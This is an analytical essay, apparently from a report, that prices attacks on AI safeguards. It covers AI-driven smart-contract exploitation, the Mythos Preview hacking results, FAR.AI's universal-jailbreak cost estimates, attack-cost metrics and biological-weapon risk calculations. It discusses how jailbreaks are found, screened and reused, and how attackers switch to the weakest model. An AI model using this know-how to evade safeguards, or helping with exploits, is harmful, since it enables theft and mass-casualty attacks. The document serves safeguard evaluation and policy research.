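The profit came from only two finds and could easily have been a loss. If GPT-5's true hit rate is two in 2,849, an attacker who scanned 1,000 contracts would spend $1,220 and have a 50% chance of finding nothing. Given sampling error alone, the long-run revenue could be anywhere from about 16 cents to $4.70 per scan.

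Rivals also threaten the profit because they may reach the money first. An anonymous rescuer recovered the money at risk from the first flaw while the researchers were arranging to do so, and a real attacker exploited the second flaw four days after the agent found it. If rivals had reached half of the value first, GPT-5's $218 profit would have become a loss of about $1,630.

The value of a flaw also depends on when it is exploited. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 when the researchers tested it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 at the contract's peak in June. An attacker who scans contracts continuously would catch more such peaks than one who scans once.

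Costs were also falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, released within about six months, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. Models are priced by the token, a unit of text, so the same budget would buy about 3.4 times as many successful exploits.

### How low a jailbreak success rate would erase the profit

Gervais and Zhou assumed that the model never refuses, and the profit in SCONE-bench depends on the same assumption. How much refusals would reduce that profit depends on when they happen. If the agent works through the whole contract before declining to write the exploit, the attacker loses $1.22, but if it declines at the start, the attacker loses perhaps 2 cents and can try again.

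The table gives the break-even jailbreak success rate per attempt, assuming that every scan needs a new successful jailbreak. The second row applies the 70% fall in token use to GPT-5's costs, and the third keeps the original costs but values the first flaw at its June peak. The last column assumes early refusals and the loss of a $5 account in one in ten attempts.

| | Profit per scan without refusals | Late refusals | Early refusals | Early refusals and bans |
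|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 7.7 cents | 94% | 21% | never pays |
| Token use down 70% | 93 cents | 28% | 2.1% | 55% |
| First flaw at its peak value | $5.87 | 17% | 0.34% | 8.8% |

On the measured figures, a 6% refusal rate late in the run would eliminate the profit, because the margin was already tiny. Stopping a spammer, who needs only one usable template, would take a much stronger safeguard. When the margin is wider, as in the second and third rows, moderate refusal rates no longer matter unless they are combined with bans.

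How strong a safeguard must be also depends on how much the flaws are worth. In Gervais and Zhou's model, if each refusal costs the attacker a full $3 scan, the break-even success rate is $6,000 divided by the value of the average flaw, which gives 30% for flaws worth $20,000 and 0.6% for flaws worth $1 million. Franco's attacks got exploit code out of Opus 4.8 21.9% of the time, which would be enough to break even on flaws worth about $27,000 or more, although Franco's judges didn't check whether the code worked.

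But if one jailbreak works for the whole batch, the attacker pays for it once and can afford up to $218 on the measured figures, or about $2,660 if token use falls by 70%. Smart contract scans are well suited to reusing a jailbreak because the requests are nearly the same. They also look like requests from an honest auditor, so an AI developer that refuses them also turns away people trying to fix the contracts. Xiao and colleagues released their benchmark partly so that contract owners could test their own code.

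Safeguards can delay an attacker as well as cost them money. Gervais and Zhou compared how long their agent took with how long 19 real flaws had stayed open before somebody exploited them. With o3-pro, the chance of producing an exploit in time was 46.5% if the agent started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27.0% if it started a day late, and 21.0% if it started a week late. They were thinking of defenders, but an attacker who spends a day looking for a jailbreak while rivals are scanning would similarly be less likely to exploit the flaw first.

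An attacker who gives up on a closed model can use an open-weight one. Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, succeeded in 18% of Gervais and Zhou's runs at about 3 cents per run, compared with 54% at $3.59 for o3-pro. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, the model costs per exploit are $166 for Qwen3 and $6,600 for o3-pro. Adding the $3 per scan that Gervais and Zhou allow for other costs makes Qwen3 the more expensive of the two, at about $16,700 per exploit compared with $12,200 for o3-pro. For small thefts, a refusal may therefore send the attacker to a model that is almost as good value. The stronger models had their advantage on the most valuable contracts, and only OpenAI's two models broke the one worth $8.59 million.

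### Mythos-class models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at hacking. The company wanted those organisations to fix their software before such models became common. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on three tests.

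An updated version of SCONE-bench had 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, while the next-best Anthropic model took about $20 million. The amount models took on the benchmark had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months for earlier models.

The other two tests use known flaws in ordinary software. The first covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them. No other model did so with the same tools, though one succeeded twice with a developer's private set-up. The second covers a wider set of 898 flaws, with a two-hour limit and some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of these in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

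The $35 million is revenue from contracts with a known flaw, so it is a poor guide to profit. A more capable model can also be worse value. If scanning a contract with a Mythos-class model cost $100 and it found flaws no more often than GPT-5 did, each exploit would cost about $142,000. It would presumably find more flaws, but at that price an attacker would still want to use a cheap model to pick out promising contracts first. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from 200 contracts at a cost of $2.39 per contract, but all 200 also had a known flaw.

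Anthropic has an interest in its model looking impressive, but outside tests support much of its account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

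Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may have been searching harder. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already run other AI tools on the code, and those tools had presumably found most of its flaws.

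The clearest gain in finding flaws was fewer false alarms, since a model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. In the browser extension test, running the model cost $90, and checking its findings would have cost five times as much. If a model does the checking for another $90, an attacker targeting an extension with 1,000 users would need to make 18 cents per user to break even, instead of 54.

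How much a jailbreak is worth depends partly on whether it produces a flaw or a working exploit. Many models can find flaws, so a jailbreak that gets a Mythos-class model to find one may add little to what an attacker could already do. A jailbreak that gets the model to write a reliable exploit for a widely used browser is worth much more, because few other models can write one.

### Most flaws go unused

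If finding flaws were all that held attackers back, attacks should have surged along with AI-assisted discovery. Public registers had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), which also uses VulnCheck's data, reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

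When the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited holds steady, about twice as many flaws are exploited. Other counts show smaller increases. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, compares a 105% rise in published flaws with a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about two thirds higher than for 2025.

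The 1.4% figure is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, avoids dividing one count by the other because more organisations can now register flaws, so the total would have grown even if people had not been finding flaws any faster. Registers mostly contain flaws that defenders find. A criminal who finds a flaw keeps it secret, at least until somebody notices the attacks.

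Many of the flaws AI finds are serious. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's system. VulnCheck (2026) found evidence of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws it credited to AI in the first half of the year, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general.

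According to Hinton, by the time of release attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in October 2026. This is probably because attackers don't need many flaws. One good exploit for popular software can reach thousands of victims, and the gang then has to steal the data, negotiate the ransoms and move the money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Florêncio and Herley, explains why most possible attacks never happen, and its explanation also applies here. A gang already short of people to launder its money would gain little from using a jailbroken model to find ten more flaws.

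It might gain more from speed. Google attributes this year's rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in previously secret flaws. Its researchers think criminals may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which shows where the flaw was. Tenable reports that the median time organisations take to install a fix has grown from 32 days to 43.

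Suppose the number of unprotected systems halves every 43 days. An attacker whose exploit is ready on day 5 can still reach 92% of them, while one whose exploit is ready on day 30 can reach 62%. A model that saves the attacker those 25 days therefore lets them reach about 50% more systems, even if it finds no new flaws. If a model refuses and the attacker switches to another that takes ten days longer, the attack still goes ahead but can reach about 15% fewer systems.

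## Putting a dollar price on breaking a model's safeguards

An attacker who scans thousands of smart contracts can use the same jailbreak on all of them, so the cost of finding it, *F* in the break-even formula, matters more than the success rate of a single request. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published estimates of this cost for four leading models, ranging from $24 to more than $14,200. The cost for a single model also varies with how the attacker searches and how sure they want to be of the result.

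### How FAR.AI tested the models

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. It collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, and FAR.AI ran 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced tester put together.

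The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful purpose, and the other half ask for technical details that have few innocent uses. Three AI graders score each answer for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it passes all three.

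Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI dropped weak combinations early. It first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If the combination worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tested it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. FAR.AI calls a combination universal in a domain if it works on at least 75% of the full set.

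| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Someone with the expert's list would need an average of 1.3 tries to find one for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini. Most of a skilled attacker's effort therefore goes into acquiring the skill, which the dollar figures leave out.

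For Grok 4.5, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI overstated this result in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where it wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information out of the model in every domain. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten in biology from the expert's list. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

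All four developers have since released newer models, so the July ranking may already be out of date. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) put Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, like FAR.AI's ranking. But the newer Grok 4.7 High now ranks third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released as recently as November 2026, but reports success rates rather than prices. The per-attempt attack success rate for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. If each attempt cost 2 cents, a success against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons would cost about $1.40. That is the cost of an answer to one request, so it isn't comparable to the cost of a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the questions an attacker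 might have.

### How the price is calculated

FAR.AI's simplest price is its total spending on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. By this measure, a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 costs $24. (This can be lower than the $58 overall because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts once in the overall figure but once in each domain's own figure.)

A real attacker can stop at the first good jailbreak, so FAR.AI also calculates the expected spending of an attacker who tries the candidates in random order. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and keeps it if it works on at least four. They then test the remaining candidates on more requests, 103 in all, and stop when one works on at least 75% of them.

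The number of requests, 103, comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With that many, an attacker has a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. FAR.AI also counts candidates with middling scores as fractions of a jailbreak. Under its formula, a candidate that scored exactly 75% in the test counts as about a third of a jailbreak, and one that scored 80% counts as nearly a whole one.

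The expected cost is then the product of four quantities:

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × near-duplicate factor

If a share *s* of candidates pass the screen, the attacker makes 8 + 95*s* attempts per candidate. The near-duplicate factor raises the price when the working jailbreaks resemble one another, which FAR.AI measures by how many techniques two combinations share.

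Some made-up numbers give prices close to Grok's. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, 15% of candidates pass the screen and 30 candidates in 1,000 work. The attacker makes about 22 attempts per candidate, at a cost of $1.11, and tries 33 candidates on average to find one that works, which brings the total to $37. If the 30 working candidates overlap so much that they count as only 5.5 distinct ones, the formula multiplies this total by 30/5.5, giving $202. Without the screen, the attacker makes all 103 attempts on every candidate, and the adjusted cost is $936.

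FAR.AI's actual figures for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 are $206 with the screen and $954 without it. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreaks for either model. The other prices are:

| | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without screening | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
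| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screening | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

Screening saves the attacker more on Gemini than on Grok, presumably because fewer candidates get past the first eight requests. In cyber, it cuts the price by a factor of 10.7 for Gemini and 4.6 for Grok. It could cut the price by a factor of about 13 at most, when almost every candidate fails the screen.

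When FAR.AI varied its assumptions, the order of the models never changed, but the prices did. Grok's median price across the five domains was $122 with a three-request screen, $164 with eight requests and $323 with thirty.

The order of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post gives $24 as the price of Grok's weakest domain, cyber, but cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in the table once screening and confirmation are included. Probably many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks are variations on a few ideas or only just passed the 75% bar, both of which raise the price in the longer calculation.

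The penalty for near-duplicates is questionable. FAR.AI argues that similar jailbreaks are harder to find than varied ones, like one slightly bigger needle in a haystack instead of many scattered ones, but its attacker picks candidates at random. If 30 candidates in 1,000 work, this attacker needs about 33 tries on average, whether the 30 are all different or nearly identical. The expected cost in the made-up example is therefore $37, and the $202 figure is too high for anyone who needs just one jailbreak.

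Similarity between jailbreaks matters more after the developer responds. One fix might block all 30 variations of the same idea, but 30 unrelated jailbreaks would each need their own. In the break-even formula, near-duplicates reduce *n*, the number of usable outputs before the developer blocks the attacker, but don't change *F*.

### What "over $14,200" means

FAR.AI puts the price of breaking the safeguards on either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,200 in every domain. This figure is a statistical lower bound that depends on how much FAR.AI tested.

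If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, by what statisticians call the rule of three. An attacker who draws from the same pool should then expect to try at least 330 or so candidates, and FAR.AI puts the cost of that at $14,200, or about $43 per candidate. This bound rises with the number of candidates tested, even if the models are no more secure. With no successes, FAR.AI's formula would have given $142,000 after 10,000 candidates and $1,420 after 100.

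The bound also applies only to average spending, so some lucky attackers will spend less. If exactly 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak within 35 tries, spending at most about $1,500.

FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 figure for every model and domain where it found no jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure shows only that a random search of this size wasn't enough to find one. It doesn't show whether Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better than Grok at refusing to help with biological weapons.

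### Reasons the true cost may be lower or higher

The graders miss many successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the successes. In biology, they missed a third of the successes. If they missed that share for every jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and would usually fall below the 75% bar.

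The errors probably aren't spread that evenly. Graders are more likely to miss a vague or partial answer than a detailed one, and the same graders did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. FAR.AI acknowledges there may be more jailbreaks than it counted, but doesn't think this affects the comparison between models.

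FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which change the prompt in response to the model's answers. These cost more per target but can work on models that resist fixed prompts. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test was not meant to be the hardest possible. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that sustained automated attacks can still break even the best-tested models. Franco's attacks worked on one request at a time, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

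Other omissions make the prices too low. The prices cover only what the developer charges for queries, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. At $100 an hour, three hours spent writing similar software would cost $300, more than the $206 search. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct. It cites research finding that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models' answers worse, but an attacker who can't tell whether an answer is right may still need an expert.

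Account bans could add more than any of these. In FAR.AI's formula, the cost of a search is proportional to the price per attempt, which was 5 cents in the made-up example. If one attempt in ten got a $5 account banned, the price per attempt would rise to 55 cents and the search would cost about $2,200 instead of $202. If bans added only 9 cents per request, the upper estimate for Moonshot's fake accounts, the search would cost about $570.

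FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are "not a price anyone would pay on a market". CAPTCHA solutions have a market price because thousands of customers buy the same thing from competing sellers. A seller who spent $206 finding a jailbreak could profit by selling it to 50 people for $10 each, about a twentieth of the search cost, as long as the jailbreak kept working.

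### Measuring effort in computation, calls or hours

Dollar prices change whenever a developer changes what it charges. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Cryptographers have long judged a code by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want a similar measure for language models.

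They let an attack make up to λ attempts at each request and record two things. One is the risk *R*(λ), the share of requests broken within λ attempts. The other is *C*(λ), the average amount of computation spent per request by then, where the attack stops at its first success. Plotting *R* against *C* as λ increases gives a risk-compute curve. To compare models, they use the computation needed to break half of the requests:

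*C*₅₀ = the smallest *C*(λ) for which *R*(λ) ≥ 50%

Pricing an attack can reverse the impression its success rate gives. On a small model from the Qwen2.5 family, one attack that calculates its changes from the model's internal workings broke 73% of requests within ten attempts, while ready-made templates broke 94%. The rates are fairly close, but the first attack needed about 18 times as much computation to break half of the requests.

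Ehghaghi and colleagues also followed another small model, Tulu 3, through its training. After an early stage, the templates needed 52 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests. By the final stage they needed only 26 trillion, so the released version took half as much computation to jailbreak as an earlier one.

All of these costs are tiny in dollars. The most expensive attack took up to ten hours on one graphics processor to work through 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most 5 cents. Computation is a useful measure for comparing attacks on small open models, but on a hosted model the attacker's main costs are probably labour and lost accounts.

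Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target model instead, because each call gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. Their score gives every failed attack zero and every successful one

1 − *c*(*K*/*N*)²

where *K* is the number of calls after the first, *N* is the most the attack could make, and *c* is the size of the penalty. They set *c* at 0.2, so a success always scores at least 0.8. They then average the scores over all requests.

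The value of 0.2 is not based on evidence about real attackers or real monitoring. One of the attacks that Menon and Cheng tested always used all its calls, so the penalty cut its per-request ASR by exactly one fifth on each of three models, from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8%, and from 60% to 48%. For that attack, the adjusted score adds no information to the ASR.

Because the penalty depends on the share of the budget used, it can also favour the more conspicuous attack. A success that uses all 20 of its allowed calls scores 0.8, while one that uses 125 out of 250 scores 0.95, even though the second attack gives the developer about six times as many chances to notice. A penalty in dollars would avoid this. If each call has a one in ten chance of losing the attacker a $5 account, 20 calls cost $10 in accounts on average and 125 calls cost $62.50.

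UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reports that this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. At $100 an hour, the cost of that work rose from about $17 to $700. UK AISI describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, but it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

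Expert-hours account for the labour and adaptive attacks that FAR.AI's prices leave out, but they depend heavily on who does the work. In results from Gray Swan's public contests covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, while those who did averaged 133 successes each. An hour of work by one of the best testers may achieve more than a month of work by an ordinary criminal.

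Models have become harder to jailbreak because of engineering work on their safeguards. More capable models aren't automatically more resistant, and differences in capability account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, according to Davies's figures.

The security firm Fabraix's benchmark, Adversarial Cost to Exploit, measures the cost of a different kind of attack. An automated attacker tries to make an AI agent leak information or do something its owner hasn't authorised, and the benchmark adds up what the attacker spends on tokens. Smith's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Costs $10.21 to Breach* reports results for six cheap models. Breaching Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $10.21 on average, breaching GPT-5.4 Nano cost $1.15, and breaching each of the other four cost between 52 and 87 cents. The victim of these attacks is the agent's owner, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its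 customer, so the figures don't show what it would cost to get help with a crime.

### What a successful jailbreak is worth

None of these measures includes how much money the attacker would make. A price of $10.21 would deter someone who wanted to steal $5 worth of data, but not someone who wanted to steal $5,000 worth.

The measure in *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) does include the consequences. It multiplies the severity of a harmful act by the likelihood that someone who gets the model's answer could carry it out. The paper estimates this likelihood from the execution cost, meaning the money, skill and equipment required. An AI model rates both severity and execution cost from 1 to 5.

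Chen and colleagues found that models refuse most reliably when the act would be hard to carry out. Among requests of middling severity, one of OpenAI's open-weight models complied with 34.4% of those that were easiest to carry out and none of the hardest. Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations were mostly easy to carry out, while the standard test sets contained more of the hard ones. A low success rate on those test sets may therefore be a poor guide to how models respond to the requests people usually make.

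Chen and colleagues regard this pattern as a flaw in the models, but it could be reasonable. A scale of 1 to 5 counts the worst catastrophe as only five times as bad as the mildest harm. If a nuclear attack is a million times worse than an insult, a developer should refuse to help with the attack even when the user is very unlikely to succeed. A model's help may also matter most for difficult acts, since people can already do the easy ones without it. A later attempt to score severity, after the suspension of Fable 5, aimed to separate more of these factors.

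When a crime's income is known, the jailbreak's price can go straight into the break-even calculation. In the smart contract test by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 made a simulated profit of $218 from scanning 2,849 contracts. Suppose Grok 4.5 could do the same work at the same cost, and one universal jailbreak lasted for the whole batch. FAR.AI's prices for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the same domain include $24, $206 and $954, depending on how the attacker searches. The attacker would make $194 at the lowest price, make $12 at the middle one and lose $736 at the highest. A quoted attack cost is therefore hard to use without knowing the search method.

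If scanning cost 70% less, the attack would be profitable at any of Grok's prices, but not at $14,200. Extortion may be profitable even at $14,200. At the earlier example's average of $15,000 per attack, one attack would cover the cost of the search, and almost all the income from a second would be profit.

Criminals often don't need a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on one kind of request is enough for scanning contracts, and most of the attackers in the Cisco logs only had to claim they had permission. FAR.AI's prices are more relevant to people who need answers to many different questions, such as someone trying to build a weapon from scratch.

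### Attackers can choose the weakest model

An attacker who can use any of several models pays the lowest price among them. For cyber requests in FAR.AI's test, that was Grok's $206. If Anthropic had made Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak, an attacker for whom Grok was good enough would still have paid $206. If Grok's safeguards had matched Fable's, the attacker could have switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the price would have risen only to $581. It would have risen above $14,200 only if Google had also strengthened Gemini's safeguards. FAR.AI concludes that the security of all frontier models together depends greatly on the weakest one an attacker can use.

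FAR.AI's own researchers switched models for the same reason. Closed models often refused to rate how harmful the test requests were, so the researchers used open-weight models instead. They wrote many of the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI had reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past that model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain it tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous version worked on it unchanged.

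When an attacker switches models, each additional model they try gives a developer another chance to notice and report them. The weaker model may also not be capable enough. If only a Mythos-class model can write a certain browser exploit, the price of jailbreaking Grok is irrelevant to someone who needs that exploit. For that attacker, jailbreaking Fable 5 is worth the higher price if its output brings in at least $14,000 more than Grok's would. The strongest models therefore need the strongest safeguards, even though weaker models are easy to jailbreak.

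As a remedy, FAR.AI proposes its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of the known techniques in the test, or easily found combinations of them, can reliably get detailed help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends layering filters on requests and answers with monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal activity. Some developers already use such defences, so others wouldn't need to invent new ones. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the whole test after their developers had spent more than a year improving their safeguards.

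FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Passing it doesn't show that a model is secure, since it covers only fixed prompts, and a developer could block the listed techniques without fixing the underlying weaknesses. FAR.AI has kept some of its attacks private, which should make it harder to pass that way. The standard is also based on what other developers have achieved, not on how much harm a jailbreak could cause, so a poorly protected model could pass if every developer had weak safeguards.

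A common minimum standard would raise the lowest price of breaking a closed model, which is the price that matters to an attacker who can choose between them. It would do much less about open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro can run it without the filters and monitors that the standard relies on, and can keep using it after DeepSeek releases a safer version.

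## Help with biological weapons: rare attackers and very large harm

Someone who wants to start an epidemic isn't after profit, so expected harm takes the place of the break-even rate. The extra harm to expect each year because a model is available is

number of people who try × added chance of success from the model × harm per successful attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses historical cases, expert judgement and comparable events to estimate how much AI could increase the risk from lone attackers. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths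 a year, which it values at about $100 billion. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Safeguards lower this toll by reducing the share of attackers who get working help. If the others gain nothing, the toll is 1,200 expected deaths a year when one attacker in ten gets working help, and 120 when one in a hundred does. FAR.AI's lower bound for the cost of a jailbreak in biology is $14,200, but this cost reduces the toll only if it makes people give up.

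### From red-team hours to expected deaths

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect safeguard tests to this kind of estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, a hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and must show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

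The developer assembles a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of an attack, then hires a red team (people who attack the system to test it) to get them answered. Each tester produces a curve showing how many requests they got answered for the time they spent evading the safeguards. Testers keep their accounts even when they would have been banned, because constant bans would slow the testing down. For each ban they would have received, the developer adds to the tester's time however long a second team needed to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

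The next step turns these hours into a delay. Suppose a novice makes *Q* useful requests a day, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days in total. If *p*_pre(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days with an unguarded model, the chance with safeguards, *p*_post, satisfies

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

So if the safeguards cost an attacker 40 days, the attacker reaches on day 60 the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 20. By then many people will have given up. If *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the average harm per success and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers persist, the expected harm is

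*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* with the guarded model and without any model, and compares the difference with the threshold. UK AISI, three of whose staff co-wrote the paper, presents this calculation as the missing link between red-team results and estimates of real risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten novices a year make an attempt, and that every 30 days half of those still trying give up. The project takes 300 days without an AI model and 60 days with an unguarded one. Anyone who finishes has a one in ten chance of carrying out an attack, and an attack kills 1,000 people on average.

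| | Days to finish | Share of attackers who last that long | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 25% | 250 |
| Safeguards that cost 90 days | 150 | 3.1% | 31 |
| Safeguards that cost 150 days | 210 | 0.8% | 8 |

If the threshold is ten extra deaths a year, safeguards pass only if they take up at least about 135 days of an attacker's time, so safeguards that take up 90 days fail and those that take up 150 days pass.

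The developer also has to keep testing after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks and some will publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use the model's help. The developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so in this simulation it has time to react. An attack that needs only a few answers wouldn't leave that time, and Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to make for such harms.

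### The inputs that nobody has measured

Red-team hours are the best-measured part of this calculation. The number of attackers and the harm per success come from expert surveys, and expected deaths are proportional to both. In the example, a model whose safeguards take an attacker 150 days to bypass adds about seven expected deaths a year. With 100 attempts a year instead of ten, it adds 68, too many for the safeguards to pass. With ten attempts a year but a million deaths per successful attack instead of 1,000, it adds 6,800.

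According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons in roughly a year. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the cases to the authorities, which the law didn't require it to do. So it is unclear how many of these people were curious, how many were writing novels and how many had bought equipment. If there were 300 of them, and between one in a hundred and one in ten went on to spend two weeks on the project, there would be between three and 30 attempts a year.

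Developers' reports of blocked misuse also don't necessarily show that an attacker was stopped. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) covers the company's statement that it had stopped research that could have led to biological weapons, but scientists can do such research without wanting to hurt anyone.

The delay that a developer needs is less sensitive to these inputs than the death toll is. With 100 attempts a year, the safeguards in the example have to delay an attacker by about 210 days instead of 135. With a million deaths per attack, the required delay rises to almost 240 days. It never exceeds 240, because at that point using the jailbroken model is no faster than having no model. A developer who doesn't know how many attackers there are could therefore aim to make jailbreaking take longer than the time the model saves. Clymer and colleagues note that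 experts may be able to judge this directly, without the rest of the calculation.

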